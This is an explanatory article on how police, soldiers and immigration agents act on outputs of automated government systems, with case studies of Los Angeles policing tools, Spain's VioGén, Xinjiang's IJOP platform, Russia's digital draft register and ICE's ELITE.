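# Security Forces and Automated Government Decisions: How Police and Soldiers Come to Enforce What AI Systems Select

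## What it means to enforce an automated decision

Governments use software to help choose whom the police stop, whom immigration agents detain and what an army attacks. Some of these systems are little more than scoring sheets, while others learn from large amounts of data. Security forces enforce an automated decision when they use physical coercion to act on such a system's output.

In a hypothetical case, a city buys software to find people who sell guns without a licence. The software combines delivery records, phone data and old arrest reports, and it puts a third-floor flat at the top of its list. A supervisor reads the entry for a minute and approves a raid. At six the next morning, four officers break down the door and find a retired couple in bed.

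The city set the policy by deciding what to look for, which records to count, and how high a score had to be before an address went on the list. The software made the automated decision, meaning a selection or determination about a person or place that software produces from fixed rules or a learned model. The supervisor gave the authorisation, and the officers carried out the act of force. UNODC and OHCHR's *Resource book on the use of force and firearms in law enforcement* (2017), a handbook from the UN's crime and human rights offices, defines force to include any physical means that may harm a person or damage property. Breaking the door is therefore force even if nobody gets hurt, and so is using handcuffs.

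The supervisor comes late in this chain. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that the human reviewer often appears only after designers have fixed the objectives, the data and the trade-offs. He is writing about adaptive systems that run city services, but the point also applies to a plain list. If the city chose to count arrests that never led to a charge, a supervisor who sees only the score cannot tell.

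The Los Angeles Police Department first deployed Operation LASER, a programme against gun violence, in 2011. Analysts picked people from arrest reports and interview cards and scored them. They gave five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a prior arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on the person's record, plus one point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years. The twelve highest scorers in a police area went on its list of "Chronic Offenders". The area's commander approved the list and assigned officers to each person, who might send a letter, check for warrants or knock on the person's door.

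The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes visits to eight areas that were supposed to use a points system to list people. Five took names from officers' informal referrals, and two ignored the points altogether. Most people on the lists had few or no contacts with the police, often because officers could not find them. The programme was also only partly automated, since analysts chose whom to score.

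### The people who carry it out

The term "security forces" covers police, armed forces, border and immigration agents, and paramilitary bodies that may use force for a state. A paramilitary force is an armed body with a military structure outside the regular army, such as a gendarmerie or a state militia. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) uses a slightly narrower term, "law enforcement official", for everyone who exercises police powers, including soldiers and state security forces when they do police work. Unlike "security forces", this term excludes soldiers in combat.

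The executing officer is the police officer, soldier or agent who physically carries out the decision. In the invented case, the executing officers are the four at the door, not the supervisor or the analyst who maintains the software.

Discretion is the executing officer's lawful freedom to choose whether and how to act. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, places police officers among the "street-level bureaucrats", public servants who apply general policy to particular people. They have to treat everyone alike and also respond to each case, and these demands conflict. Removing an officer's discretion prevents him from going easy on a friend or being hard on a group he dislikes, but it also prevents him from sparing a retired couple when he meets them and concludes that they were selected by mistake.

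### Binding, advisory and pressured outputs

An output is binding if the executing officer must act on it, as with some of the police lists in Xinjiang, in western China. It is advisory if the officer may formally accept or reject it.

Agencies have a legal reason to prefer the word "advisory". The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, and a companion directive sets a similar restriction for criminal law enforcement. As Green points out, almost any nominal human involvement puts a decision outside the letter of such a rule, so an agency can add a person who clicks "approve" and change very little else.

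A large class of outputs, called pressured outputs, falls between the two. They are optional on paper but hard to refuse. The pressure may come from an arrest quota that is quickest to fill from the list, a caseload that leaves five minutes per file, or a performance score that drops with each rejection. Recent immigration raids in the United States raise the question of how far such advice functions as an instruction.

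The Los Angeles Chronic Offender lists put some pressure on officers to stop the people named. The standard bulletin on each person told officers that the person was not wanted, and that its contents could not justify a detention or an arrest without additional specific facts. Yet officers who received a name had to report to their commander every two weeks on what they had done about it, which gave an officer with nothing to report a reason to make a stop. Another programme document suggested that officers who saw a listed person "may stop them". The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General asked the department to make clear that every stop needs its own legal ground.

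In Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner, a police officer enters her answers to 35 questions into a system named VioGén, which scores her risk from "negligible" to "extreme". The score guides how much protection she gets. Spain trains its police to overrule the score when the evidence contradicts it, but officers accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. An outside audit by Eticas, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, gives the same figure and concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm.

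The figure does not fully support that conclusion. Officers might accept 95% of scores because most look right to them. They might also lack the time to do anything else. A police union told the reporters that in some places one officer handles more than 100 victims. Or officers may be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. This bias can lead a person to miss a danger because no alert came, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. Researchers have studied both errors in experiments.

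The acceptance rate alone does not show which of these explanations is correct, but the women's outcomes provide a little more evidence. Of 98 homicide victims whose scores appeared in judicial reports, 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk, so officers let at least some badly wrong scores stand. The interior ministry objects that some of these killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner. It also credits the system with reducing repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the government has since announced a major overhaul, and the 95% figure predates that change.

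A formal model shows how pressure can influence even an officer who sees the errors. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel and Das (2026) treat discretion as a budget: frontline workers, such as caseworkers and triage nurses, follow a default policy and may override it only a fixed number of times over a set period. Because each override leaves one fewer for later, a worker should use one only if it would achieve more in the present case than it could if kept for the time that remains. A careful worker will therefore knowingly let smaller errors through. In their data, overrides peak on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, which is consistent with workers using them up too quickly, although Monday's cases may differ from Thursday's. Police rarely face an explicit cap, but an officer who believes his sergeant will tolerate only two or three rejections a month is in much the same position.

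### What the officer can inspect

With fixed rules, such as the Los Angeles points system, a person has written down in advance what counts and for how much. An officer who has the scoring sheet can recalculate a man's score, and can dispute an entry if he knows that the man left the gang years ago. But the inputs may still be unclear. The Los Angeles programme documents did not define a violent crime or a gang member, and gave no rule for arrests that ended without a conviction, so two analysts could both follow the rules and score the same man differently.

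A learned model takes its weights from past data instead of from a written rule. Face recognition software uses such a model to compare an image with a store of photographs and return likely matches. An officer cannot follow the calculation that linked two faces. He often gets a confidence score, which is the system's own estimate of how likely the match is to be correct, but the score is informative only if somebody has tested it against outcomes, for example by counting how many matches with a score of 90% were correct. He can also check the match by looking at the two faces, though this is a limited safeguard. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London, where police judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate. He also describes a Detroit case in which police arrested a man solely on a match that was clearly wrong.

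Language-model tools are learned models that produce text. An agency might use one to summarise a case file or to search its records for contradictions. The officer can read the output and, if the tool quotes its sources, check the quotations, but he cannot see what the tool left out, which in a summary of a criminal case could be an alibi. *Policy Central* (2026) gives figures for a model-based tool that reviews police policy documents, not people, and attaches quotations to every finding. Only about 40% of the conflicts it flags are real, though a reviewer can catch the false ones by reading the quoted passages. The tool also misses nearly four in ten of the known conflicts in a test set, and checking quotations will not reveal those.

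### Four hard cases

As a working definition, security forces enforce an automated decision when software selects a person or place and, because of that selection, an officer uses force or goes out ready to use it.

A speed-camera fine falls outside the definition because software reads the number plate and the driver is notified by letter, without a visit from an officer. If the driver never pays and the police come to seize the car, they are collecting a debt. That case also falls outside the definition, unless software selected this driver from among everyone who owes money.

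An arrest warrant that shows up in a database usually falls outside the definition as well, because a judge decided on the arrest and the database only transmits that decision. But if a camera system matches a passer-by's face to the photograph on the warrant, an arrest based on that match falls inside the definition. Although a judge issued the warrant, software identified the passer-by as the man it names.

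Police who patrol a predicted crime area are enforcing an automated decision, though only just, because software chose the place and armed officers went there as a result. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), PredPol, a program that the Los Angeles police used, analysed ten years of crime data and drew ten boxes, each about 500 feet by 500 feet, where it predicted property crime in the next 12 hours. The department tracked how long officers spent in the boxes, partly by GPS. But driving through a street is not force, and the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General found that most visits were short and that officers seldom initiated anything during them. Officers begin to use force when they stop somebody, and the prediction contains no facts about that person.

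A drone that fires without approval is not a case of enforcing an automated decision, because there is no executing officer. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets through sensor processing rather than human input. Someone switches the weapon on but may not know which target it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. That person therefore has no particular decision to carry out or refuse. A drone that proposes a target and waits for an operator to fire does count, though the strike may look identical from the ground. States are negotiating over autonomous weapons separately, and in November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on an international instrument without a mandate for a binding treaty,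 according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Two bodies of law

Human rights law governs policing. Under the principle of legality, domestic law must define clearly when officers may use force and for what purpose. Necessity requires officers to try non-violent means first, use the least force that will work, and stop once they have achieved the aim or can no longer achieve it. Under proportionality, they must weigh the harm that force would cause against the threat that the person poses. For example, UNODC and OHCHR say that police must let a petty thief escape if they could catch him only by shooting. The United Nations principles on firearms, which are guidance to governments rather than a treaty, allow officers to use them only when there is a grave danger to life, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

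Most of these questions depend on what officers find when they arrive, which a list drawn up the day before cannot contain. The law also imposes a duty of precaution in planning operations. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), soldiers had killed suspects whom they honestly but wrongly believed to be about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights held that the poor control and organisation of the operation violated the right to life, although the shooting itself did not.

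The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, governs fighting in war. It generally allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, but soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Proportionality has a different meaning here, because the expected harm to civilians is weighed against the military advantage of the attack. The rules for a soldier depend on the task. According to UNODC and OHCHR, a soldier who searches houses or makes arrests as part of law enforcement is bound by the same human rights law as a police officer, and also by the law of armed conflict where that applies.

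## Outputs that officers must act on: Xinjiang and Russia's draft register

Xinjiang is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 the government sent up to a million of them, by credible estimates, to detention camps that it called education and training centres. Officials found many of these people through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a surveillance system that flagged residents as suspicious and sent their cases to officials, who had to investigate and report back.

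Outsiders know the system best through the phone app that officials used. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it for the report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The researchers had no password and never connected to the servers, so they rebuilt what screens they could from the code. They could see the app's instructions to officials, but not the calculations on the central computers.

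### From a checkpoint to a task on a phone

Machines collected some of the data, and officials gathered the rest in person. At some checkpoints, "data doors" recorded the identifying numbers of people's phones without their knowledge, while other equipment read identity cards and faces. Drivers had to swipe their identity cards to buy petrol, and the platform also appears to have drawn on household electricity readings. Since 2014 the government had sent 200,000 employees of state agencies and companies to visit residents regularly, and the app had fields for details as minor as blood type and exact height. It also had a menu of 36 "person types" for special attention, such as people who had returned from abroad, who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", or who seldom used their front door.

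Much of the platform seems to have applied simple "if a, then b" rules. If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, an official had to find out why. A phone that went silent or a relative's new phone number could also set off an inquiry. Inkyfada's *“Integrated Joint Operation Platform” Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019), a translation of a leaked Party bulletin from June 2017, reports that one such rule identified at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times with the same identity card. Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system also used more complex analysis.

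The platform then sent an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. If a household had used an unusual amount of electricity, the official saw the dates and the meter reading and had to go and ask about them. He then decided which explanation to select from a menu that included new appliances, renovation, farming, and power tools with no reasonable domestic use. He also had to mark whether he thought the police should investigate in depth, and his answers went back to the centre.

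Checkpoint alerts left less to the officer's judgment. When the platform matched a passer-by through an identity card, a phone or a face, the officer's screen showed what to do. The code suggests that the instruction could be to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest him immediately. An officer instructed to make an arrest had nothing left to determine, although the code cannot show how often officers received that instruction or whether they always obeyed it.

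A former detainee whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim described being stopped because of such an alert. He moved around freely for a week after his release from a detention centre. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police took him to a station. He protested that the police had released him as innocent. The officers didn't dispute this, but told him that the list changed every day and that he should keep away from public places.

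### One week in June 2017

The China Cables, a set of secret Party documents that journalists published in November 2019, include figures on what happened to people after the platform flagged them. Inkyfada's *“Integrated Joint Operation Platform” Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019) covers 19 to 25 June 2017 in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. That week, the platform sent local governments the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

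| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

Officials probably could not find most of the 5,508. The bulletin goes on to report that people had moved away or died, or that somebody else was using their documents. But it also lists public officials and university students who were "difficult to handle", so some of the 5,508 may have been at home. Excluding all 5,508 raises the share that ended up in a camp or a cell from 67% to 87%.

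The table has no row for people whom officials checked and cleared. Any such people must be among the 419 without an outcome. If officials almost never clear anyone, their inquiries are hard to describe as human review, even when they question people in person.

The figures contain some errors, but they are too small to change the overall shares much. The numbers for the four prefectures add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total, and the local figures for surveillance do not match their total either.

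The prefectures also differed. Hotan sent 75% of its flagged people to the camps, Kashgar 68%, Aksu 55% and Kezhou only 28%. Hotan criminally detained about one in six, while the bulletin lists no criminal detentions for Kashgar, which had five times as many flagged people. Perhaps the platform flagged people for different reasons in different places. Under the bulletin, prefectures were to choose among detention, camp, interrogation and lesser controls according to the number and weight of the "tags" on each person, so a different mix of tags would lead to different measures. Local leaders may also have applied the same instruction more or less harshly. In either case, someone well above the person who went to the house probably chose the measure.

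Four days later the Party command issued another order. According to Inkyfada's *“Integrated Joint Operation Platform” Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2019), the platform had counted about 1.87 million Uyghur users of Zapya, an app for sharing files between phones, and had picked out 40,557 who also had other tags. Local officials had to check them one by one and report within three days. In Kashgar that meant checking more than 5,000 people a day. Where officials could not yet rule out suspicion, they were to put the person into "concentrated training", so an official in a hurry needed a reason to leave somebody free rather than a reason to detain them.

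### The Aksu list and the government's denial

A second leak shows what the flags looked like for individual people. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which researchers received from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster. For each detainee, the spreadsheet gives the date of detention, the batch in which the platform flagged the person, and a reason in a sentence or two. One woman, "Ms. T", was sent to a camp for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from a foreign number. The spreadsheet records the calls' length to the second, and when the researchers rang the number, her sister answered.

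Oudtshoorn Courant's *Big data turbocharged repression in China's Xinjiang* (2020) reports that the Chinese government describes the camps as vocational training centres. The government has also claimed that its predictive technology targets criminals "with precision". The Aksu list counts against both claims. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10% of the detentions, and did not accuse these people of committing or plotting violence. According to the entries, about four in five of this group were detained because a relative or acquaintance was under suspicion. Officials detained others on the list for studying the Quran, repeatedly switching off their phones, or being young.

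Some checks on the list's authenticity are stronger than others. Human Rights Watch compared nearly 200 identity numbers with an official blacklist and found two matches, which proves little. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as immediate relatives, and the call to Ms. T's sister confirmed one entry in detail. A forger could have used real names, but many of the list's reasons for detention closely match the app's categories, and the spreadsheet left Xinjiang in late 2018, months before anyone had published an analysis of the app.

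The bulletins are consistent with the Aksu list and the IJOP app. Zapya appears both in the June 2017 order and among the reasons in the Aksu list. The IJOP app has menu options for people already in "criminal detention" or "political education", the same two outcomes that the bulletin counts. The three kinds of evidence became public by separate routes, which makes it more likely that they describe one real system.

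However, they describe the platform as it was between 2016 and early 2020. By the end of that period, officials were also using its data to vet applicants for police jobs and to choose people for labour transfers. A procurement notice from January 2020 shows that the same state contractor had built a version for Yinchuan, a city in another region with a large Muslim population. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six government systems, including the platform, but it relies on public documents and acknowledges gaps in what these reveal about covert systems. None of this establishes whether officers in Xinjiang still received the same missions in 2025 and 2026.

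### Officers under the same watch

The bulletin for the week in June assigned the checks to the police, village-level organisations, visiting work teams, and "ten household joint defense", a scheme that enlists neighbouring households in security work. An official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that, when the platform was new, the village committee and the police went together to take away anyone an evaluator had marked as suspicious. China's constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve every arrest, but the researchers found no sign that either took part.

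There is less evidence about some other forces. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs farms and towns in the region, had 340 of the flagged Zapya users in its divisions. The bulletin does not specify whether its militia, police or civilian staff visited them. Neither the bulletins nor the analysis of the app distinguishes regular officers from auxiliary police, the contract staff who work beside them.

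The software that gave them their tasks also monitored all of them. The app recorded an officer's GPS position whenever he submitted information. One screen, "leader supervision", let superiors see how many tasks each subordinate had completed, and another, "my score", rated the official's own progress. A poor record could have serious consequences. The campaign also detained officials whom the Party thought disloyal, and Human Rights Watch notes that those from ethnic minorities were in the most danger. An official in Xinjiang had to consider that he might be put on a list himself, whereas an officer in Los Angeles who ignored a name from the Chronic Offender list only had an awkward report to write.

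Officials worked carelessly despite the supervision. According to the official interviewed in 2019, every area had a quota for arrests, and officials eventually filled it with drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours, and people they considered lazy, then accused them of extremism. Because these arrests owed more to the quota than to the platform, the camps may have held many people whom no software had selected.

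The official also described how colleagues handled their missions. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they visited him and asked whether he had been working in the fields and hadn't gone anywhere. Once he said yes, they entered his answer and closed the task. They rarely marked anybody as suspicious any more, partly because they could never have finished the missions if they had taken each one seriously, and perhaps also because some had a bad conscience. The official wasn't sure which it was.

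This is a single anonymous account and concerns the period after the camps had filled up. But the June 2017 bulletin already contains a complaint about "mediocre handling" of difficult cases, which suggests that superiors had noticed careless work early on. The officials evaded the order by giving the platform an answer it would accept. This was not discretion in the proper sense, because they had no lawful freedom to skip an inquiry.

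### Russia's electronic military register

Russia has a simpler binding system. Men aged 18 to 30 are liable for military service, and for years many avoided it by making sure nobody could hand them a summons. A 2023 law stopped this by treating a summons as received once the authorities have sent it through the state services website, whether or not the man has seen it (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russia’s lower house backs digital draft notices, legal consequences for evading mobilisation*, 2023).

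According to *Delivery of conscription summonses*, a page by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), a man may not leave Russia from the day an office enters his summons in the register, even if he has not missed the appointment. If he fails to appear within 20 days of the date in the summons, he also may not drive, take out a loan, or register property or a business. These later bans would need the cooperation of traffic police, banks and registry clerks, while the exit ban depends on border guards. Meduza (2024) described plans to send the Defence Ministry's list of restricted men to the Border Service, a branch of the FSB security agency, with updates at unspecified intervals.

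An enlistment office decides whom to summon, and in this respect the register resembles a database that transmits a judge's warrant. But the summons triggers the exit ban automatically, and no official considers whether the man summoned is likely to flee. A border guard who stops him is enforcing that automated decision and can use force if he tries to walk on.

The system took a long time to work. The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (2025) reported a nationwide launch in May 2025. The first known refusal at a border came that September, when a 28-year-old man tried to fly from Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport a few days after receiving a summons. According to IStories' *Russia Implements First Travel Ban Due to Military Register* (2025), the officers told him that the ban showed in their database and "there's nothing they can do". He told the story himself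 on Telegram, and IStories warned that it might be fake because the notice he posted did not name an enlistment office. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Blocks First Citizen From Leaving Country* adds that the officers sent him to his local draft office because only that office could lift the ban.

At the end of 2025 most men with a summons could still leave Russia, the lawyer Artem Klyga says in Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025). The later bans were mostly not enforced. One reader received a notice of restrictions in November but kept taking out loans without difficulty. Klyga explained that nobody had written the rules for activating the restrictions.

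Enforcement of the exit ban has increased since then. Kohanets's *Russia Automatically Bans Men From Leaving Country After Missing Military Enlistment Summons* relays a report of a full-scale rollout in March 2026. UNN's *In Russia, conscripts are effectively not allowed to leave the country* reports that Idite Lesom, an exiled group that helps men avoid the army, heard from 73 conscripts who tried to leave between 18 and 31 August, and that border guards had turned back 23 of them. That share, nearly a third, is not an enforcement rate, because men with a problem are more likely to contact such a group and the figures do not show how many of the 50 who got out were under a ban. The reports from August and September 2026 also cover only exits, so they give no reason to think that the bans on loans and driving now work.

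Several of these cases began with bad or late data. One man checked the register before his flight to Yerevan and found no restriction. Border guards refused him anyway, and the ban appeared in the register a few minutes later. An enlistment office in Novosibirsk cancelled a man's summons after the border service turned him back, but the service turned him back again two days later because it had not received the correction, according to 24tv.ua's *Пастка на кордоні*.

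The clearest error concerned a 24-year-old reservist who had already done his military service. He had answered a summons in November 2025, and the enlistment office had pasted a mobilisation order into his papers during the visit. UNN's *In Russia, reservists have begun facing restrictions on leaving the country* reports that the register still listed him as having failed to appear, and that the office restricted his travel because of that entry. He learned of the restriction at passport control in Krasnodar. NV's *У Росії почали обмежувати виїзд за кордон для військовозобов'язаних у запасі* reports that Idite Lesom cautioned against concluding from one case that reservists in general now face exit bans.

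An operator of Russia's draft register can make exceptions that the officer at the desk cannot. After hackers broke into the company that develops the register, journalists found that its software allowed an operator to quietly delete men's records, cancel their summonses and hide them from conscription lists. Meduza notes that it remains unclear whom the military meant to protect.

### Simple rules and complex predictions

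An officer can check a fixed rule more easily than a learned model, so the rule would seem to leave him more discretion. The reservist's papers, for example, were better evidence of his visit than the register.

But noticing a mistake is of little use to an officer who has no power to act on it. Everyone involved knew why Ms. T had been detained, and the police who interrogated her asked about the sister who had made the calls, but she was still sent to the camp. A simple rule can even make refusal harder, because its output is a yes or a no. A superior can easily see whether the officer complied, and the officer cannot defend himself by saying that the score was low or the match looked doubtful. He can use that defence when a prediction comes with a confidence score, unless the agency converts the score into a yes or a no before he sees it.

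The evidence from both countries is limited, because both systems appear to rest largely on simple rules and no one has compared officers who received the two kinds of output under otherwise equal conditions. The difference between the two systems seems to come from how much they depend on information from the officer. The platform in Xinjiang relied on officials for facts that its sensors could not collect, such as where a villager had spent the past few days, so a tired or reluctant official could close a case by typing in a harmless answer. A Russian border guard doesn't have to supply any information. He sees the ban on his screen when a man hands over his passport, and only an enlistment office, which may be far away, can remove it.

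## Advice that works as an instruction: immigration raids in the United States

An American immigration officer has more freedom than a border guard at a Russian airport. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people from within the United States, gives its officers a map of possible targets, and no published rule obliges them to arrest anybody on it. But in the autumn of 2025, officers in Oregon also had a daily arrest goal. Some of the people they arrested sued, so several officers have had to testify about how they used the map and what they did when they arrived at a location.

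### How ELITE works

The map is part of ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which the data company Palantir develops for ICE. The system became publicly known in January 2026 through 404 Media's article *‘ELITE’*, which was based on internal ICE material, procurement records and sworn testimony. The outlet later published a version of the user guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

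The New Republic's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid* lists some of the data sources named in the guide. They include CLEAR, which may be a Thomson Reuters investigation product, as well as the Department of Health and Human Services and the agency that processes visa and citizenship applications. People appear on the map as pins. When an officer selects a pin, the app shows a dossier with the person's name, date of birth, photograph and Alien Registration Number, a unique government identifier.

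The dossier also contains a confidence score for the address. According to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*, the score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how likely the person is to be at that address now. Officers use it to decide whether a visit is worth making.

An officer can select people one at a time, or draw a shape around an area to select many at once. Filters for personal details, criminal history, location and type of operation narrow the results. 404 Media, citing the guide, reports that a supervisor then approves the selections before officers make arrests. It is unclear how closely supervisors check the selections. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), a legal analysis of the system, found almost no public information about its safeguards for human review, its accuracy or officers' training.

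At a court hearing in December 2025, a deportation officer identified in the record as J.B. compared ELITE to Google Maps. He said officers use it to see how many possible targets are in a place, and that they prefer denser places. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* quotes him as saying "you're not going to go there" about an example house with a single pin and a 10% likelihood that the person lives there.

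A hypothetical example shows why density matters so much. Suppose the scores are accurate, one house has a single pin with a score of 90, and an apartment complex has 40 pins with a score of 30 each. Officers can expect to find an average of 0.9 targets at the house and 12 at the complex. A team that wants eight arrests would therefore do better at the complex, even though about 28 of its 40 pins are probably wrong. When the officers arrive, they won't know which pins are right, and they will also meet neighbours who have no pin.

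In January 2026 Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, defended officers in Minneapolis who had demanded proof of citizenship from bystanders. She called the operations "targeted enforcement" and said officers may ask the people around a target who they are and why they are there. The former federal prosecutor Elie Honig objected that standing near an operation hardly suggests someone is in the country illegally. The dispute matters more when officers pick an area for its density, because there are more bystanders to question for each target.

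The score also does not show whether ICE may deport the person. J.B. and his colleagues said that the map shows people with an "immigration nexus". Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, which describes the judge's later opinion, reports that this term can mean only some past contact with the immigration authorities, and can apply even to immigrants who came lawfully and have since become citizens. A pin with a score of 95 may therefore give the correct address of an American whom ICE has no power to deport. The judge also noted testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking," "not accurate", although no one has published error rates.

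### The department's account of the tool

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, describes ELITE much more modestly. It says the tool produces "normalized address data", which suggests software that tidies up addresses from different records. According to *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026), the department explains in its January 2026 inventory of AI systems that ELITE uses generative AI to extract information from records and warrants, to find accurate addresses and "build usable enforcement leads".

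The description matters under M-25-21, a White House budget office memorandum that encourages federal agencies to use more AI but requires risk management practices for "high-impact" systems. The DHS inventory lists 238 uses of AI, and the department rates 55 of them as high-impact. Another 49, including ELITE, are listed as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". The department's reason is that ELITE's outputs are not "a principal basis" for decisions with legal or other significant effects on individuals.

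This classification exempts ELITE from the memorandum's risk management practices, such as assessing the system's impact and monitoring it in use. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can challenge the classification. Hendrix found more than 80% of the risk management fields empty across all systems in the inventory, so a different classification might not have changed much in practice.

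The user guide is hard to reconcile with the department's account. It describes ELITE as a "targeting tool" for finding and prioritising "high-value targets", and J.B. testified that officers used it to decide where to go. The department could answer that a pin alone never leads to an arrest, since officers still watch the building, check vehicles and question people. It could add that choosing an apartment complex is a decision about a place, not an individual. This defence may work for area searches, at least if "principal basis" is read literally. It is weaker where an officer selects a named person from the map, reads his dossier and gets a supervisor's approval to arrest him.

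ELITE may also come under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, which governs programmes that compare records about people across federal agencies. Where the act applies, the agencies need a formal agreement, and a person must have notice and a chance to verify the data before the government acts against him. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public record of an agreement or notices, but they think the record contains too little information to establish that ELITE is a "matching program" under the act.

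Palantir has long run ICE's case-file system, and in 2025 ICE paid the company to add ImmigrationOS, software for prioritising whom to arrest, tracking people who leave the country on their own, and managing cases up to deportation. ICE awarded this work without competition, arguing that it was urgent and that only Palantir could deliver it. ELITE's full name appears in a $29.9 million supplement to a Palantir agreement from September 2025, but it is unclear whether ELITE is part of ImmigrationOS or a separate product.

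ICE would probably defend the award by citing Palantir's experience and the need for its systems to work together. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues answer that an agency could use this argument forever, because each contract makes it more dependent on the same supplier. The advocacy group Just Futures Law has sued ICE and DHS to obtain the contracts, the training material and their correspondence with Palantir.

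### Woodburn, 30 October 2025

On 30 October 2025, ICE arrested more than 30 farmworkers in and around Woodburn, Oregon, a farming town where 63% of the residents are Hispanic. It was one of the state's largest immigration raids in recent memory.

The raid began after the Portland field office passed on "intelligence" about an apartment complex. In the team's group chat, one officer called the site "target rich". Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues, like several news reports, connect this phrase with ELITE. In the testimony that the court cited, however, it meant that number plates linked several vehicles at the complex to owners with a criminal or immigration nexus. The tip from Portland may still have come from ELITE.

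Officers watched the complex before dawn and read out plate numbers at random to a colleague, who ran them through a database. They saw a man get into a white van, and the check showed that the van's registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming that the driver was its owner. The team later claimed to have suspected smuggling or trafficking, but the judge rejected that claim as unfounded and a pretext.

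A woman the court calls M-J-M-A- was on her way to work that morning, apparently in this van. An officer photographed her and searched for her face with Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. Customs and Border Protection operates the app, which both it and ICE have used since May 2025.

The first search returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned somebody else. In the judge's view, officers could know only that she might match people whose photographs were already in the system, and they would have needed fingerprints to be certain.

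ICE has reportedly claimed that a Mobile Fortify result is a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. Hendrix contrasts this claim with a case that 404 Media documented, in which the app misidentified a woman twice during a raid. The woman was probably M-J-M-A-, so the two accounts should not be counted as separate failures. The two searches gave different answers, so they cannot both have been definitive, though a single case cannot show how often the app errs. The officer recognised that the result was uncertain, but the search did not lead the team to release her.

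ICE took her to a detention facility in Tacoma, Washington, the same day. Within hours, her lawyers asked a federal court in Oregon to order her release, and ICE let her go a few days later. Bartholomew (2025) reports in *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* that immigration lawyers could reach only five of the people arrested in the raid. All five won their release and a declaration that their detention had been unlawful. Their cases may not be typical of the other 25 or more people arrested.

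### Eight arrests a day

One ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. Camilla Wamsley, the regional director for Oregon, Washington and Alaska, told a court that she had set an internal goal of 30 arrests a day for the whole region, double the figure for 2024, according to Maldanado in the Oregon Capital Chronicle. Four teams making eight arrests each would have met that goal. Presidential adviser Stephen Miller spoke publicly of 3,000 arrests a day nationwide.

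M-J-M-A-'s lawyers alleged in the *Petitioner's Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) that officers had conducted a "dragnet" in Woodburn to meet a quota. The number gave officers a reason to prefer places where they could make many arrests quickly. The government could reply that it was a goal, not a quota, and it is unclear what happened to a team that fell short. The Corvallis Advocate's *Federal Judge Blocks Warrantless Arrests by ICE in Oregon* reports that immigration arrests in the state peaked in late autumn, after federal officials launched an operation targeting geographic areas.

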